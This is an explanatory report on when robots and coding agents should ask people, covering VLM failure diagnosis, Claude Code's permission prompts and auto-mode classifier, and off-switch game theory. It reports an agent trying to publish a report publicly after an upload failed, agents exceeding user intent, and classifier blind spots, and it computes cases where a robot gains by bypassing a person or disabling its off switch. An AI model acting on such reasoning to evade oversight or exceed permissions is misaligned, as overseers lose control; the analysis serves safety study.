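Pathak and Krishna calculated the first four rows. The last three are new arithmetic with their formula, not results from their paper.

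At a query cost above 8, even a robot that is always wrong shouldn't ask. The query cost may also rise with each question, as it does in *ESearch-R1* (2025), which trains an agent to search for objects and raises the cost to allow for the person's fatigue. If the person is right only 50% of the time and wrong 35% of the time, the break-even falls to 0.24, as it would if the query cost doubled to 6.

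Higher stakes make asking more attractive only if asking makes a wrong repair less likely. If a wrong repair is extremely harmful, the query cost hardly matters and the robot should do whatever leads to fewer wrong repairs. After asking, it is right with probability 0.80 + 0.15p, which is higher than p only if p is below 0.80/0.85, or about 0.94. A robot that is right 96% of the time would be right only 94.4% of the time after asking, so asking would lead to more wrong repairs even if the query cost were zero.

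Unhelpful replies don't lower this cap. Someone who is right 40% of the time, wrong 2.5% of the time and otherwise says they don't know gives the same cap of 0.94, although asking them is worth half as much. Someone who is right 95% of the time and wrong 1% of the time would raise the cap to 0.99. The calculation also assumes the robot has to attempt a repair. If a wrong repair could be disastrous, leaving the object alone may be better than acting or asking.

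### Weighing the answer against the robot's own evidence

When asking takes no time or effort, advice can do harm here only because the robot follows every definite answer. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) instead uses Bayes' rule to combine a person's answer with a machine's own probabilities.

Suppose there are three possible causes: a weak grip, a heavy object and a slippery surface. The robot gives 90% to a weak grip and 5% to each of the others, and the person says the object is heavy. The person would give this answer 80% of the time if the object were heavy, and 10% of the time if the grip were weak, assuming wrong answers are split evenly between the two wrong causes. Multiplying these chances by the robot's probabilities gives 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 for a weak grip and 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04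 for a heavy object, so the robot should keep its own diagnosis. If it had started with 70% on a weak grip and 15% on each of the others, the products would be 0.07 and 0.12, and it should follow the person.

When the robot's doubt is spread evenly, the cap is still 0.94. Above that, the robot ignores a contrary answer, so asking has zero value rather than negative value. If the doubt is concentrated on one rival cause, the cap rises to about 0.97. For example, a robot that puts 96% on a weak grip and 4% on a heavy object should follow a person who says the object is heavy, because 0.04 × 0.80 is more than 0.024. At the original costs, the break-even rises only from 0.588 to 0.606, so combining the evidence matters mainly when the stakes are high and the robot is already quite accurate.

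In Kerrigan and colleagues' tests on distorted photographs, one image classifier was wrong 11.1% of the time and people were wrong 9.99% of the time, but the two combined were wrong 6.62% of the time. Ten labelled examples were enough to get useful estimates of the method's settings.

The method assumes that, for any given true cause, the person's mistakes are unrelated to the robot's. *HARPS* (2021), a planning system that treats a person as one of a robot's sensors, makes the same assumption, and *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) points out that the method depends on it. The assumption would fail if, for example, the person and the robot were looking at the same misleading camera view. The person's agreement would then be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

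### What six models did with the choice

Pathak and Krishna tested six open vision-language models (models that take images and text as input) with 7 to 16 billion parameters. The models diagnosed two types of failure from eight camera frames. In a grasp failure, the object slipped out of the gripper because the grip was weak, the object was heavy or the surface was slippery. In a detection failure, the robot couldn't find the object because it was hidden, absent, badly lit or called by a name the robot didn't know. For each type, the researchers used 25 failures to measure a model's accuracy and another 35 or 36 to test its decisions.

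When the models had to pick a cause without help, they were right on 31–34% of the grasp failures, while always naming the most common cause would have been right on 40%. On detection failures, Pixtral-12B scored 42% and Cosmos3-Nano scored 39%, compared with 31% for always naming the most common cause. These two results are exceptions to the paper's claim that accuracy from images was never better than this kind of guessing, but the gaps are only four and three failures out of 36, so they could easily be chance.

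A model that is right 32% of the time should ask if the query cost is below about 5.3. The paper gives a margin of about 10 percentage points on the 32%, but a standard 95% interval for 25 failures is wider, from about 17% to 52%, so the break-even cost could be anywhere from 3.6 to 6.5. Asking is still clearly right at a cost of 1 or 3 and clearly wrong at 10, but the best choice at 6 is uncertain.

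Asking helped a lot. The four models with results on this were right 70–81% of the time after asking. A robot that started from 32% and followed the rule above would be right about 85% of the time. The models did worse than this partly because they sometimes chose badly after the person's reply, although chance also plays a part in such a small test.

The models mostly ignored the cost of asking. As it rose from 1 to 10:

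- Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano asked on every grasp failure.
- InternVL3 asked on 97% of failures at first and still asked on 77% at the end.
- Llama 3.2 asked on only 19–29%, even when questions were cheap.
- Cosmos-Reason2 asked on anything from 11% to 89% depending on the wording of the prompt, but didn't respond to the cost.

When the penalty for asking was 10, Qwen still always asked, and lost 4.6 to 6.3 more per grasp failure than it would have by acting straight away. Llama made the opposite mistake, acting when it should have asked, and lost up to 5.05 per failure when the penalty was 1. Giving the models the rule, with the break-even point already calculated, didn't fix either mistake.

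Language models have this problem too. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026), models answered multiple-choice questions and could consult an expert. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0. At the highest penalty, models lost 1.5 points for waiting for the expert, so even a correct expert answer scored −0.5, which is worse than a wrong guess. The seven models in the main experiment still consulted the expert on 21–94% of questions. In a wider test of 46 models from nine developers, 16 clearly did so more than half the time. When there was no penalty for consulting, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased the consultation rate by 42 to 72 percentage points, but it changed the rate by between −4 and +6 points.

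Larger models won't necessarily be better at deciding when to ask. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) compared when language models act and when they hand a decision to a person. The thresholds varied widely between models, and neither size nor architecture predicted them. People seem to do better on at least some parts of the problem. Participants in *Act or Clarify?* (2026) asked more clarifying questions when they were less certain, especially when the alternative was a long answer covering every possibility, though the experiments didn't vary how burdensome it was to ask.

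Pathak and Krishna recommend taking the decision away from the model and basing it on stated costs and accuracy measured in advance. In their tests, the models' stated confidence couldn't replace measured accuracy. On every grasp failure, Qwen rated its confidence at 50 out of 100 and Cosmos-Reason2 at 100, even when answering that the cause couldn't be determined. In a study by You and colleagues, an outside rule chose between fixed answers from a model and an expert. The rule worked about as well with a single measured accuracy per model as with confidence on each question, and either version gained roughly 0.18 to 0.28 points per question over the model's own choices.

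### Reading a sensor instead of asking

The robot may already have the information it would ask a person for. Pathak and Krishna trained simple classifiers to see how much each sensor reveals about the cause of a failure. For detection failures, a classifier was right 91% of the time from camera images. For grasp failures, the best image classifier reached only 55%, while one that used the forces on the wrist and gripper reached 99%. They left placement failures out of their conclusions because the image classifier's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 60.5% when they tested it from new camera angles. It had learned where the container sat in the picture.

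The researchers then gave the models the force data as ten lines of text. With the text alone, four of the six models did better on grasp failures than always guessing the most common cause. Qwen did so only when it also had the images, which raised its accuracy from 31% to 51%. Llama reached 54% with the text alone but fell back to 31% with the images added. These differences amount to a few failures out of 35, so the ranking of the models isn't reliable.

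Reading the sensor costs 0.5 in the benchmark. With Qwen's accuracies, the expected costs for a grasp failure are:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act on the images | 7.9 |
| Read the force data, then act | 6.4 |
| Ask, at a query cost of 3 | 5.5 |
| Ask, at a query cost of 6 | 8.5 |

Asking is best at a query cost of 3 and reading the sensor is best at 6, with the switch at about 3.8. Reading the sensor and then asking would cost about 5.7 at a query cost of 3, slightly more than asking straight away. At a query cost of 6 or more, reading the sensor is best for four of the six models. It doesn't help Llama, which can't use the text alongside the images, or Cosmos-Reason2, which gained nothing from the text.

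A robot that used the force classifier directly would have an expected cost of about 1.6, while Qwen's would be 2.5 even if asking the person were free. For this type of failure, connecting a good classifier to the robot's own sensors is worth more than any question to a person who is right 80% of the time.

### When the person uses different words

The scripted person normally names the cause in words close to those of the options the model chooses from. To see how much this matters, Pathak and Krishna replayed the final step with the same information in less direct language. For instance, the person said "it kept sliding right out of the fingers" to imply that the surface was slippery.

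| Model | Accuracy with direct answers | Accuracy with indirect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Two of the models lost much of the benefit of asking because they tended to match words instead of meaning. For example, a model given the statement "only half of it is visible" could infer that the robot didn't know the object's name.

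The loss is large enough to change whether the robot should ask. Without help, Cosmos3-Nano was right about 35% of the time across the two types of failure. A direct answer was worth about 10 × (0.77 − 0.35) = 4.2, more than the query cost of 3, but an indirect answer was worth only about 1.3. The person was equally reliable in both cases, so the reliability in the formula should be the chance that the robot identifies the right cause after hearing the answer, not just the chance that the person is right.

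Rewriting the person's words in a standard form, as a separate step, might recover some of the loss. In *RoboThink* (2026), an agent that rewrote indirect requests as plain commands raised a robot's success rate from 0.57 to 0.73 in trials without added drift in its movements. Those requests were instructions rather than diagnoses, but the problem is similar.

### Whether a real person would be right 80% of the time

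Pathak and Krishna chose the 80% figure rather than measuring it. They wanted an imperfect person so that asking would carry some risk. The script's answers also don't depend on how the model words its question, so the experiment can't show whether better questions would get better answers. Qwen and Cosmos-Reason2 never asked "what went wrong?" and mostly asked about the cause they already favoured.

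Real people's accuracy probably depends on what they can see. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) showed 80 online participants six simulated robot failures each, without explanation, and only 10 got everything right. The others diagnosed later failures better when they got an explanation with context, such as "the object is hidden from view". But that explanation nearly states the cause, and a robot that could provide it would have little reason to ask.

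Grasp failures may be especially hard for a bystander to diagnose, since weight, friction and grip force are difficult to judge by eye. The simulator makes this harder because its images leave out clues that a real camera might pick up, such as an arm sagging under a heavy load. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) offers some evidence that people can help physical robots. One correction from a person restored a real robot's success after researchers moved its workspace, while feedback from a vision-language model that had seen the same video restored none of it. However, the person was correcting the robot's movements, which is a different skill from naming a hidden cause.

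If people were right about grasp failures only 50% of the time and wrong 35% of the time, an answer would be worth about 2.3 to a robot that is right 32% of the time by itself. If the penalty for asking is 3, that robot should act on its own diagnosis.

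## Permission prompts in coding agents, and how often people catch a harmful command

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it originally asked the developer for approval before every file write and every shell command. A shell command is a typed instruction that can do anything from listing a folder to deleting a database. The developer read the command and chose yes or no. This is the same question as in the opening example, but a developer may have to answer it hundreds of times a day.

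Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced an alternative in March 2026. In auto mode a classifier, which is a second language model, reads each proposed action and allows or blocks it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps:

1. Actions that only read or search go ahead without a check. So do edits to files inside the project folder, because the developer can review and undo them later.
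2. Everything else, mostly shell commands, goes to the classifier. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might sway it towards allowing something dangerous.
3. A fast first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.
4. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer.

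On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The product's *permission modes* documentation page now lists auto mode as the starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan.

### A dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly with an experiment that measured how often people catch a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also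 checked how auto mode handled the same commands.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's stayed flat.

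Chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points in either direction. How well the testers represent developers at work is less certain. The post calls them professional testers, and its chart, which Willison (2026) discusses in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them developers, but neither gives their experience. Their own files were not at risk, and some may have reasoned that a command in a test environment couldn't hurt anybody. Developers protecting their own code might do better, or they might do worse because nobody is evaluating them and many harmful commands are subtler than the planted ones. The post doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap, so part of the fall to 5% could reflect differences between long and short sessions.

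### What the answer is worth at these rates

The calculation also needs a pass rate, and the post doesn't report one for the testers. Real use offers a rough substitute. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and if almost all of those commands are harmless, the pass rate is about 0.97. In the opening example, where 95% of commands are harmless and a command gains 10 or loses 100, the value of the person's answer is then

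5 × catch rate − 9.5 × 0.03.

| Point in the session | Catch rate | Value of the answer (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 17% | 0.57 |
| Average | 13.6% | 0.40 |
| After 50 prompts | 5% | 0 |

By comparison, the adviser who caught 80% of harmful commands gave answers worth 3.525. The break-even catch rate is 5.7%. Below that, an agent that can overrule the person should ignore a rejection. Claude Code has to respect it, so each prompt would lose about 0.035, even before counting the person's time.

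In the example, the person's answer is worth nothing at a 5% catch rate because a wrongly rejected command loses the full 10 points. A coding agent can often finish the job another way, and if a wrong rejection loses only 1 point, the answer is worth about 0.22 at the same catch rate. The example also assumes that 5% of commands are harmful, which is probably too high for everyday coding and, if so, makes the answer look more valuable than it is. If 1% of commands are harmful and a wrong rejection loses 10 points, the answer is worth nothing even at a 17% catch rate.

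If the agent would otherwise act, asking a person who catches 13.6% of harmful commands can provide at most 13.6% of the value of perfect information, whatever the pass rate. Here, that limit is 0.68 out of 5.

### Why a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests this means many of them click through by reflex. The approval rate alone can't establish this, because most commands are safe. If 99% of commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of all prompts.

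Two very different reviewers can also have the same approval rate. Suppose again that 5% of commands are harmful. One reviewer approves every harmless command and catches 60% of the harmful ones. Another rejects 3% of commands at random without reading them. Both approve 97% of commands, but the first reviewer's answers are worth 3 points each and the second's are worth nothing. Telling them apart requires testing them on commands already known to be harmful, as in the experiment.

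Other evidence does point to approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering too many prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 paper on how agents handle file systems, links user review to 105 of the 290 incident reports it covers. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking.

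In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% said so. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%), perhaps because heavy users hear of more problems and face more prompts.

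None of this necessarily means that developers trust their agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep work moving. It can also be sensible. If an answer is worth 0.40 and takes more than 0.40 of somebody's time, that person is right to turn the prompt off.

### Each prompt can make later answers worse

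If prompts tire people, each question takes time to answer and also makes the person less likely to catch a harmful command at every later prompt in the session. The myopic calculation omits this second effect.

For illustration, assume that prompts cause the whole decline in the experiment, and that the catch rate falls in a straight line from 17% at the start to 5% after 50 prompts. Each prompt then lowers it by 0.24 percentage points. An agent begins a session with a command that has a 2.5% chance of being harmful. Asking about it is worth

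2.5 × 0.17 − 9.75 × 0.03 = 0.13,

so a myopic agent asks whenever the query cost is below 0.13. But suppose the agent will later ask about 20 riskier commands, each with the usual 5% chance of harm. The first prompt makes each of those answers worth 5 × 0.0024 = 0.012 less, a total loss of 0.24. The agent should leave the first question out, even if answering it takes no time. The break-even is about 11 later questions.

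The same reasoning counts against asking about routine commands "just to be safe". A prompt about a command that is almost certainly harmless has no value of its own, and it makes the person less likely to catch a harmful command. The experiment measured this decline only within a session, so it is unclear how long it lasts, and a break may restore attention.

### Asking about plans, and showing more in each prompt

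One remedy is to ask the person to approve a whole plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent researches the task and proposes its steps before it edits anything. The developer can approve the plan or ask for changes. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests.

This shows that people object when they have something substantial to judge, but not that they catch 39% of dangerous plans, because a developer may reject a safe plan in favor of a different design. To compare the two kinds of prompt on safety, researchers would have to plant dangerous steps in plans too.

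A plan also can't include steps the agent doesn't yet expect to take. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when that failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Nobody reading the original plan would have seen that step. Plan approval therefore works best alongside a check on individual actions, which needn't be done by a person.

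Developers can also answer some questions once by writing rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests this idea with people without a software background, who write plain-language limits on spending, sending, deleting and access to private information. Rules save attention, but they can be too broad. For example, if a Claude Code user always allows commands that start with "python", the agent can do almost anything by running a Python script. Auto mode therefore ignores such rules.

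The remaining prompts could be more informative. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers review an agent's requests in office tasks such as email and purchasing. Half the requests were unsafe. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send the auditor an ordinary-looking file containing the full invoice records.

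With a short conventional prompt, volunteers rejected 45% of the unsafe requests. They rejected 76% when the prompt also showed the user's original instruction, the exact action, the relevant history and a one-sentence statement of the combined effect. They rejected 68% when they saw the same facts in a plain chronological log, so most of the gain came from having the facts. The rise from 68% to 76% from organising them could be due to chance.

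With the fuller prompt, people also rejected more safe requests (14%, up from 8%), and their median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds. In the opening example, the answer's value rises from 1.46 to 2.45, which easily covers the cost of 17 more seconds at a dollar a minute. But if only 1 request in 100 is harmful, an answer to either prompt is worth nothing, because the wrong rejections outweigh the harm avoided.

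The catch rates were much higher than Anthropic's 13.6%, even with the short prompt. One likely reason is that unsafe requests were more common here. These volunteers made only 12 decisions after two practice rounds, and half the requests were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among ordinary ones. Anthropic's setup is closer to normal work with a coding agent.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether an action is recoverable, so that people can tell a reversible action from a permanent one of the same type.

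### Replacing the person with a classifier

The August post doesn't give the classifier's false-block rate, the share of harmless commands it stops. The missing rate can't reverse the comparison with people in the opening example, because at an 89% catch rate the classifier could block up to 43% of harmless commands and its verdict would still be worth at least as much as the average tester's answer. The rate matters far more when harmful commands are rare. If 1 command in 100 is harmful, the verdict has value only if the classifier blocks fewer than about 9% of harmless commands.

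In an earlier engineering article, Anthropic reported a rate of 0.4%, measured on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions. It also reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

The first pass alone missed 6.6% of those actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. In the opening example, the first pass alone is worth 3.86 and the full classifier is worth 4.11, so the full classifier is better even though it lets more harmful commands through. The first pass alone is better if a wrong block loses 1 point instead of 10. Anthropic says that a wrong block normally leads to a single retry, which makes the smaller loss more realistic, although the full classifier would again be better if harmful commands were rarer.

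Having a person also check every command the classifier allows would add little. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 planted commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. With a 0.4% false-block rate, only about 0.6% of the allowed commands in the example would be harmful. Prompting for each allowed command would avoid an average loss of 0.03 but lose about 0.30 through wrong rejections. Even a perfect reviewer's answer would be worth only 0.58 at that stage, compared with 5 without the classifier.

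These figures depend on the classifier facing dangers it handles well, and two outside studies found conditions in which it did badly. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other people's jobs had similar names. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions, partly because the agent often changed files in the project folder, and auto mode doesn't send those changes to the classifier. Of the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. At those rates, its verdict would be worth nothing in the opening example. Ji and colleagues emphasize that their stress test isn't comparable with Anthropic's figures from real use, and they tested an early version.

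In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied harm that isn't visible in the command. For example, "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but a project's settings can make it delete the source code. They ran auto mode with other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier, and hidden harm occurred in 63% of 102 dangerous tasks. Willison similarly worries that an agent could install a malicious package because another package's instructions recommend it.

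A person who sees only the command can't detect this kind of harm either, however alert they are. The researchers' system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows another model what changed. If that model rejects the changes, Caper undoes them. When Caper replaced the built-in classifier in Claude Code, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell to 7%, with the same agent and the same model judging the commands. As with the robot's force sensor, better evidence can make it unnecessary to ask a person. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the copy, so it has to block network access while the command runs.

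Anthropic also has a commercial interest in reducing prompts. In its August post, it advertises that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), and that its newer models become more practical to leave running for hours. The company commissioned the experiment and sells the classifier that performed best in it. That doesn't make the results wrong, and Willison, an independent commentator, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals. But he notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation that it resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

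The post's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, so the manual sessions may have included more work where serious harm was possible.

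The best reason to keep some human prompts is the kind of mistake the classifier makes. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite work that other people share. The user knows what they meant, and better detection of dangerous commands wouldn't give the classifier that information. If a prompt names the force-push, the user can reliably say whether they want it, provided such prompts are rare enough that they read them.

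## The off-switch game, where the person's answer is binding

A coding agent that asks for permission has to accept a "no", and a robot has to stop when its owner presses the off switch. But a capable robot may be able to disable the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a calculation much like the value of information to determine whether the robot has any reason to leave the switch alone.

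Their game has one robot, one person and one possible action. The action has some utility U for the person, who knows U but can't write down the preferences behind it. The robot wants U to be as high as possible but has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act immediately, bypassing the person, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
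- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The person then either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

The robot's incentive to defer is the expected utility of deferring minus that of the better of the other two options. This difference is the value of the person's answer when the answer is binding. In the game, asking does not itself reduce utility.

### Why deferring to a rational person never loses

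Suppose first that the person is rational, and therefore lets the action go ahead if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. The proof that deferring is never worse takes three steps:

1. Pick any possible value of U. Acting yields U, switching off yields 0, and deferring yields whichever is larger.
2. So deferring is at least as good as either alternative for every possible value of U.
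3. It is therefore at least as good on average, whatever probabilities the robot gives to those values.

If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than acting or switching off, because it prevents harmful actions while still allowing good ones. In the opening example, where carrying out a command gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, deferring to a rational person raises the expected value from 4.5 to 9.5.

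Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as exactly analogous to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. When the person's answer is only advice, the robot hears it and then picks the best act. In the off-switch game the person picks, but a rational person picks what the robot would have picked if it knew U, so the robot loses nothing by having to obey.

The proof requires the person's choice to depend on U. If lightning switched the robot off with some fixed probability, waiting would yield a mixture of U and 0, which can't beat the better of the two. A robot that believes its owner's choice is similarly unrelated to U therefore has a reason to disable the switch.

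### The incentive to defer to someone who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no one else in the car. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler can't tell good driving from bad, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

Their second theorem covers the cases in between. It assumes that the robot's belief about U follows a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ². The person approves the action with a probability that depends on U. The incentive to defer is then

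σ² × (average responsiveness) − |μ| × (probability of being overruled).

The variance σ² measures how unsure the robot is about U. Responsiveness is how much the person's chance of approving rises for each extra point of true utility, averaged over the robot's belief about U. It is zero for someone who presses the switch at random. The mean μ is what the robot expects the action to be worth, and its absolute value |μ| is how much better the robot expects its preferred choice to be than the alternative. The person overrules the robot by switching it off when it would have acted, or by approving when it would have switched itself off.

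The first term is what the robot gains because the person tends to overrule it when it is wrong. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

The formula comes from a standard identity for normal distributions. The expected utility of deferring is the average of U times the chance of approval, and the identity splits this into μ × (average chance of approval) + σ² × (average responsiveness). If μ is positive, the alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves the two terms above. (In the paper, the proof sketch swaps the cases of positive and negative μ at one step, but the final formula is right.)

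Suppose the person judges U with a normally distributed error and approves if the judged value is above 0. The person's noise, n, is the standard deviation of that error. At a noise of 1, the person approves an action worth −1 about 16% of the time, and at a noise of 3, about 37% of the time. With s = √(σ² + n²), the average responsiveness is the height of the standard normal curve at μ/s, divided by s. The probability of being overruled is the area under that curve to the right of μ/s. The following cases are this report's own calculations, not the paper's results.

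In the first, the mean is 1, the standard deviation of the robot's belief (its spread) is 2 and the noise is 1. The incentive is

4 × 0.161 − 1 × 0.327 = +0.32,

so the robot should defer. In the second, the mean is still 1, but the spread is 1 and the noise is 3:

1 × 0.120 − 1 × 0.376 = −0.26.

This robot should act without asking. The table adds the other combinations, all with a mean of 1.

| Spread of the robot's belief | Person who never errs | Noise 1 | Noise 3 |
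|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.26 |

At a spread of 1, the robot has little to learn from anyone, and the break-even noise is only about 0.9. At a spread of 2, even the person with a noise of 3 is barely worth deferring to. These figures are also the highest query costs at which deferring would be worthwhile.

### Why a binding answer can have negative value

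In the −0.26 case, the person switches the robot off 37.6% of the time, and the actions they stop would have been worth +0.68 on average. A robot that could treat the answer as advice would carry on after a "no", so an advisory answer is worth 0 here. A robot that has to obey loses an average of 0.68 on 37.6% of proposals, or 0.26 per proposal overall.

In the +0.32 case, the actions the person stops would have been worth −0.97 on average. The robot would choose to stop anyway after hearing the answer, so it makes no difference whether the answer is advisory or binding.

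Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the normal curve and allow any belief about U. They need only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each case. Those last two chances are the pass rate and the catch rate. The expected utility of deferring is

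P(good) × pass rate × average gain − P(bad) × (1 − catch rate) × average loss.

(The theorem as printed has the chance of a right decision in the last term, where the proof correctly has the chance of a wrong one.)

Take the opening example again, with a binding reviewer whose catch rate is 0.05 and whose pass rate is 0.97, like the tired developers late in a session. Deferring is worth

0.95 × 0.97 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 4.465,

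and acting without asking is worth 4.5. This is the same loss of 0.035 per prompt as in the Claude Code example.

That reviewer decides correctly on 92.4% of commands. A reviewer who was equally accurate on harmless and harmful commands would need to be right more than 65.5% of the time to be better than no reviewer.

Wängberg and colleagues model a fallible person as rational with some probability and otherwise choosing the worse option. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that modelling a person as minimising their own utility is counterintuitive. That seems a minor problem when there are only two options, because any mistake then means choosing the worse one.

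A bigger limitation is that the five numbers don't reflect which mistakes the person makes. In the +0.32 case, the person stops about 82% of the harmful actions and allows about 89% of the good ones. Putting those rates into the formula gives an incentive of 0.17. The true figure is nearly twice as high because this person mostly makes mistakes about actions that would do little good or harm.

Real reviewers may not be like that. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the planted commands even though the danger was clear. This suggests they weren't reading the prompts, and people who aren't reading can miss a serious danger as easily as a minor one. The simpler formula is probably more accurate for them.

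### A rational person who knows less than the robot

So far, we have assumed that the person knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that a robot can do better by sometimes acting without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational.

In their example, an assistant has code for deleting some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

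| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and defers only about modern code, the average rises to 7/4. This is because legacy code is worth running on average, and the person would otherwise refuse it on version 1.0, where it works.

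The assistant could do better still by telling the person which code it has. The person would then refuse only the two harmful combinations, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the robot can tell the person everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to them without losing anything. Partial remedies are less dependable, because giving the person more information, or the robot less, sometimes means that the robot defers less often under the best policy.

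### A robot that is wrongly sure of itself

The calculation uses the robot's own belief, and the robot may be overconfident. Suppose that the correct spread is 2 and the person's noise is 1, so deferring is worth 0.32. If the robot believes its spread is 1, it calculates −0.02 and bypasses the person. It can make the same mistake by thinking the person less reliable than they are. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* adds that the original result also depends on the game being played only once and on feedback being free. (*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* takes its name from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the game, and from corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.)

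Designers could make the robot less certain than its evidence warrants, but that can also lead to worse decisions. If the correct spread is 1 and the noise is 3, a robot that believes its spread is 2 will defer, expecting to gain 0.04, but will lose 0.26. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

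A robot may also become more certain for good reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates the approach with an AI whose goal is written inside a sealed envelope. If the AI makes paperclips and its owner says the envelope doesn't mention paperclips, it stops. But if the AI can work out the contents some other way, it needs its owner less and less. In the table, when a robot's spread narrows from 2 to 1 and its mean stays at 1, it goes from wanting the off switch to slightly preferring not to have it.

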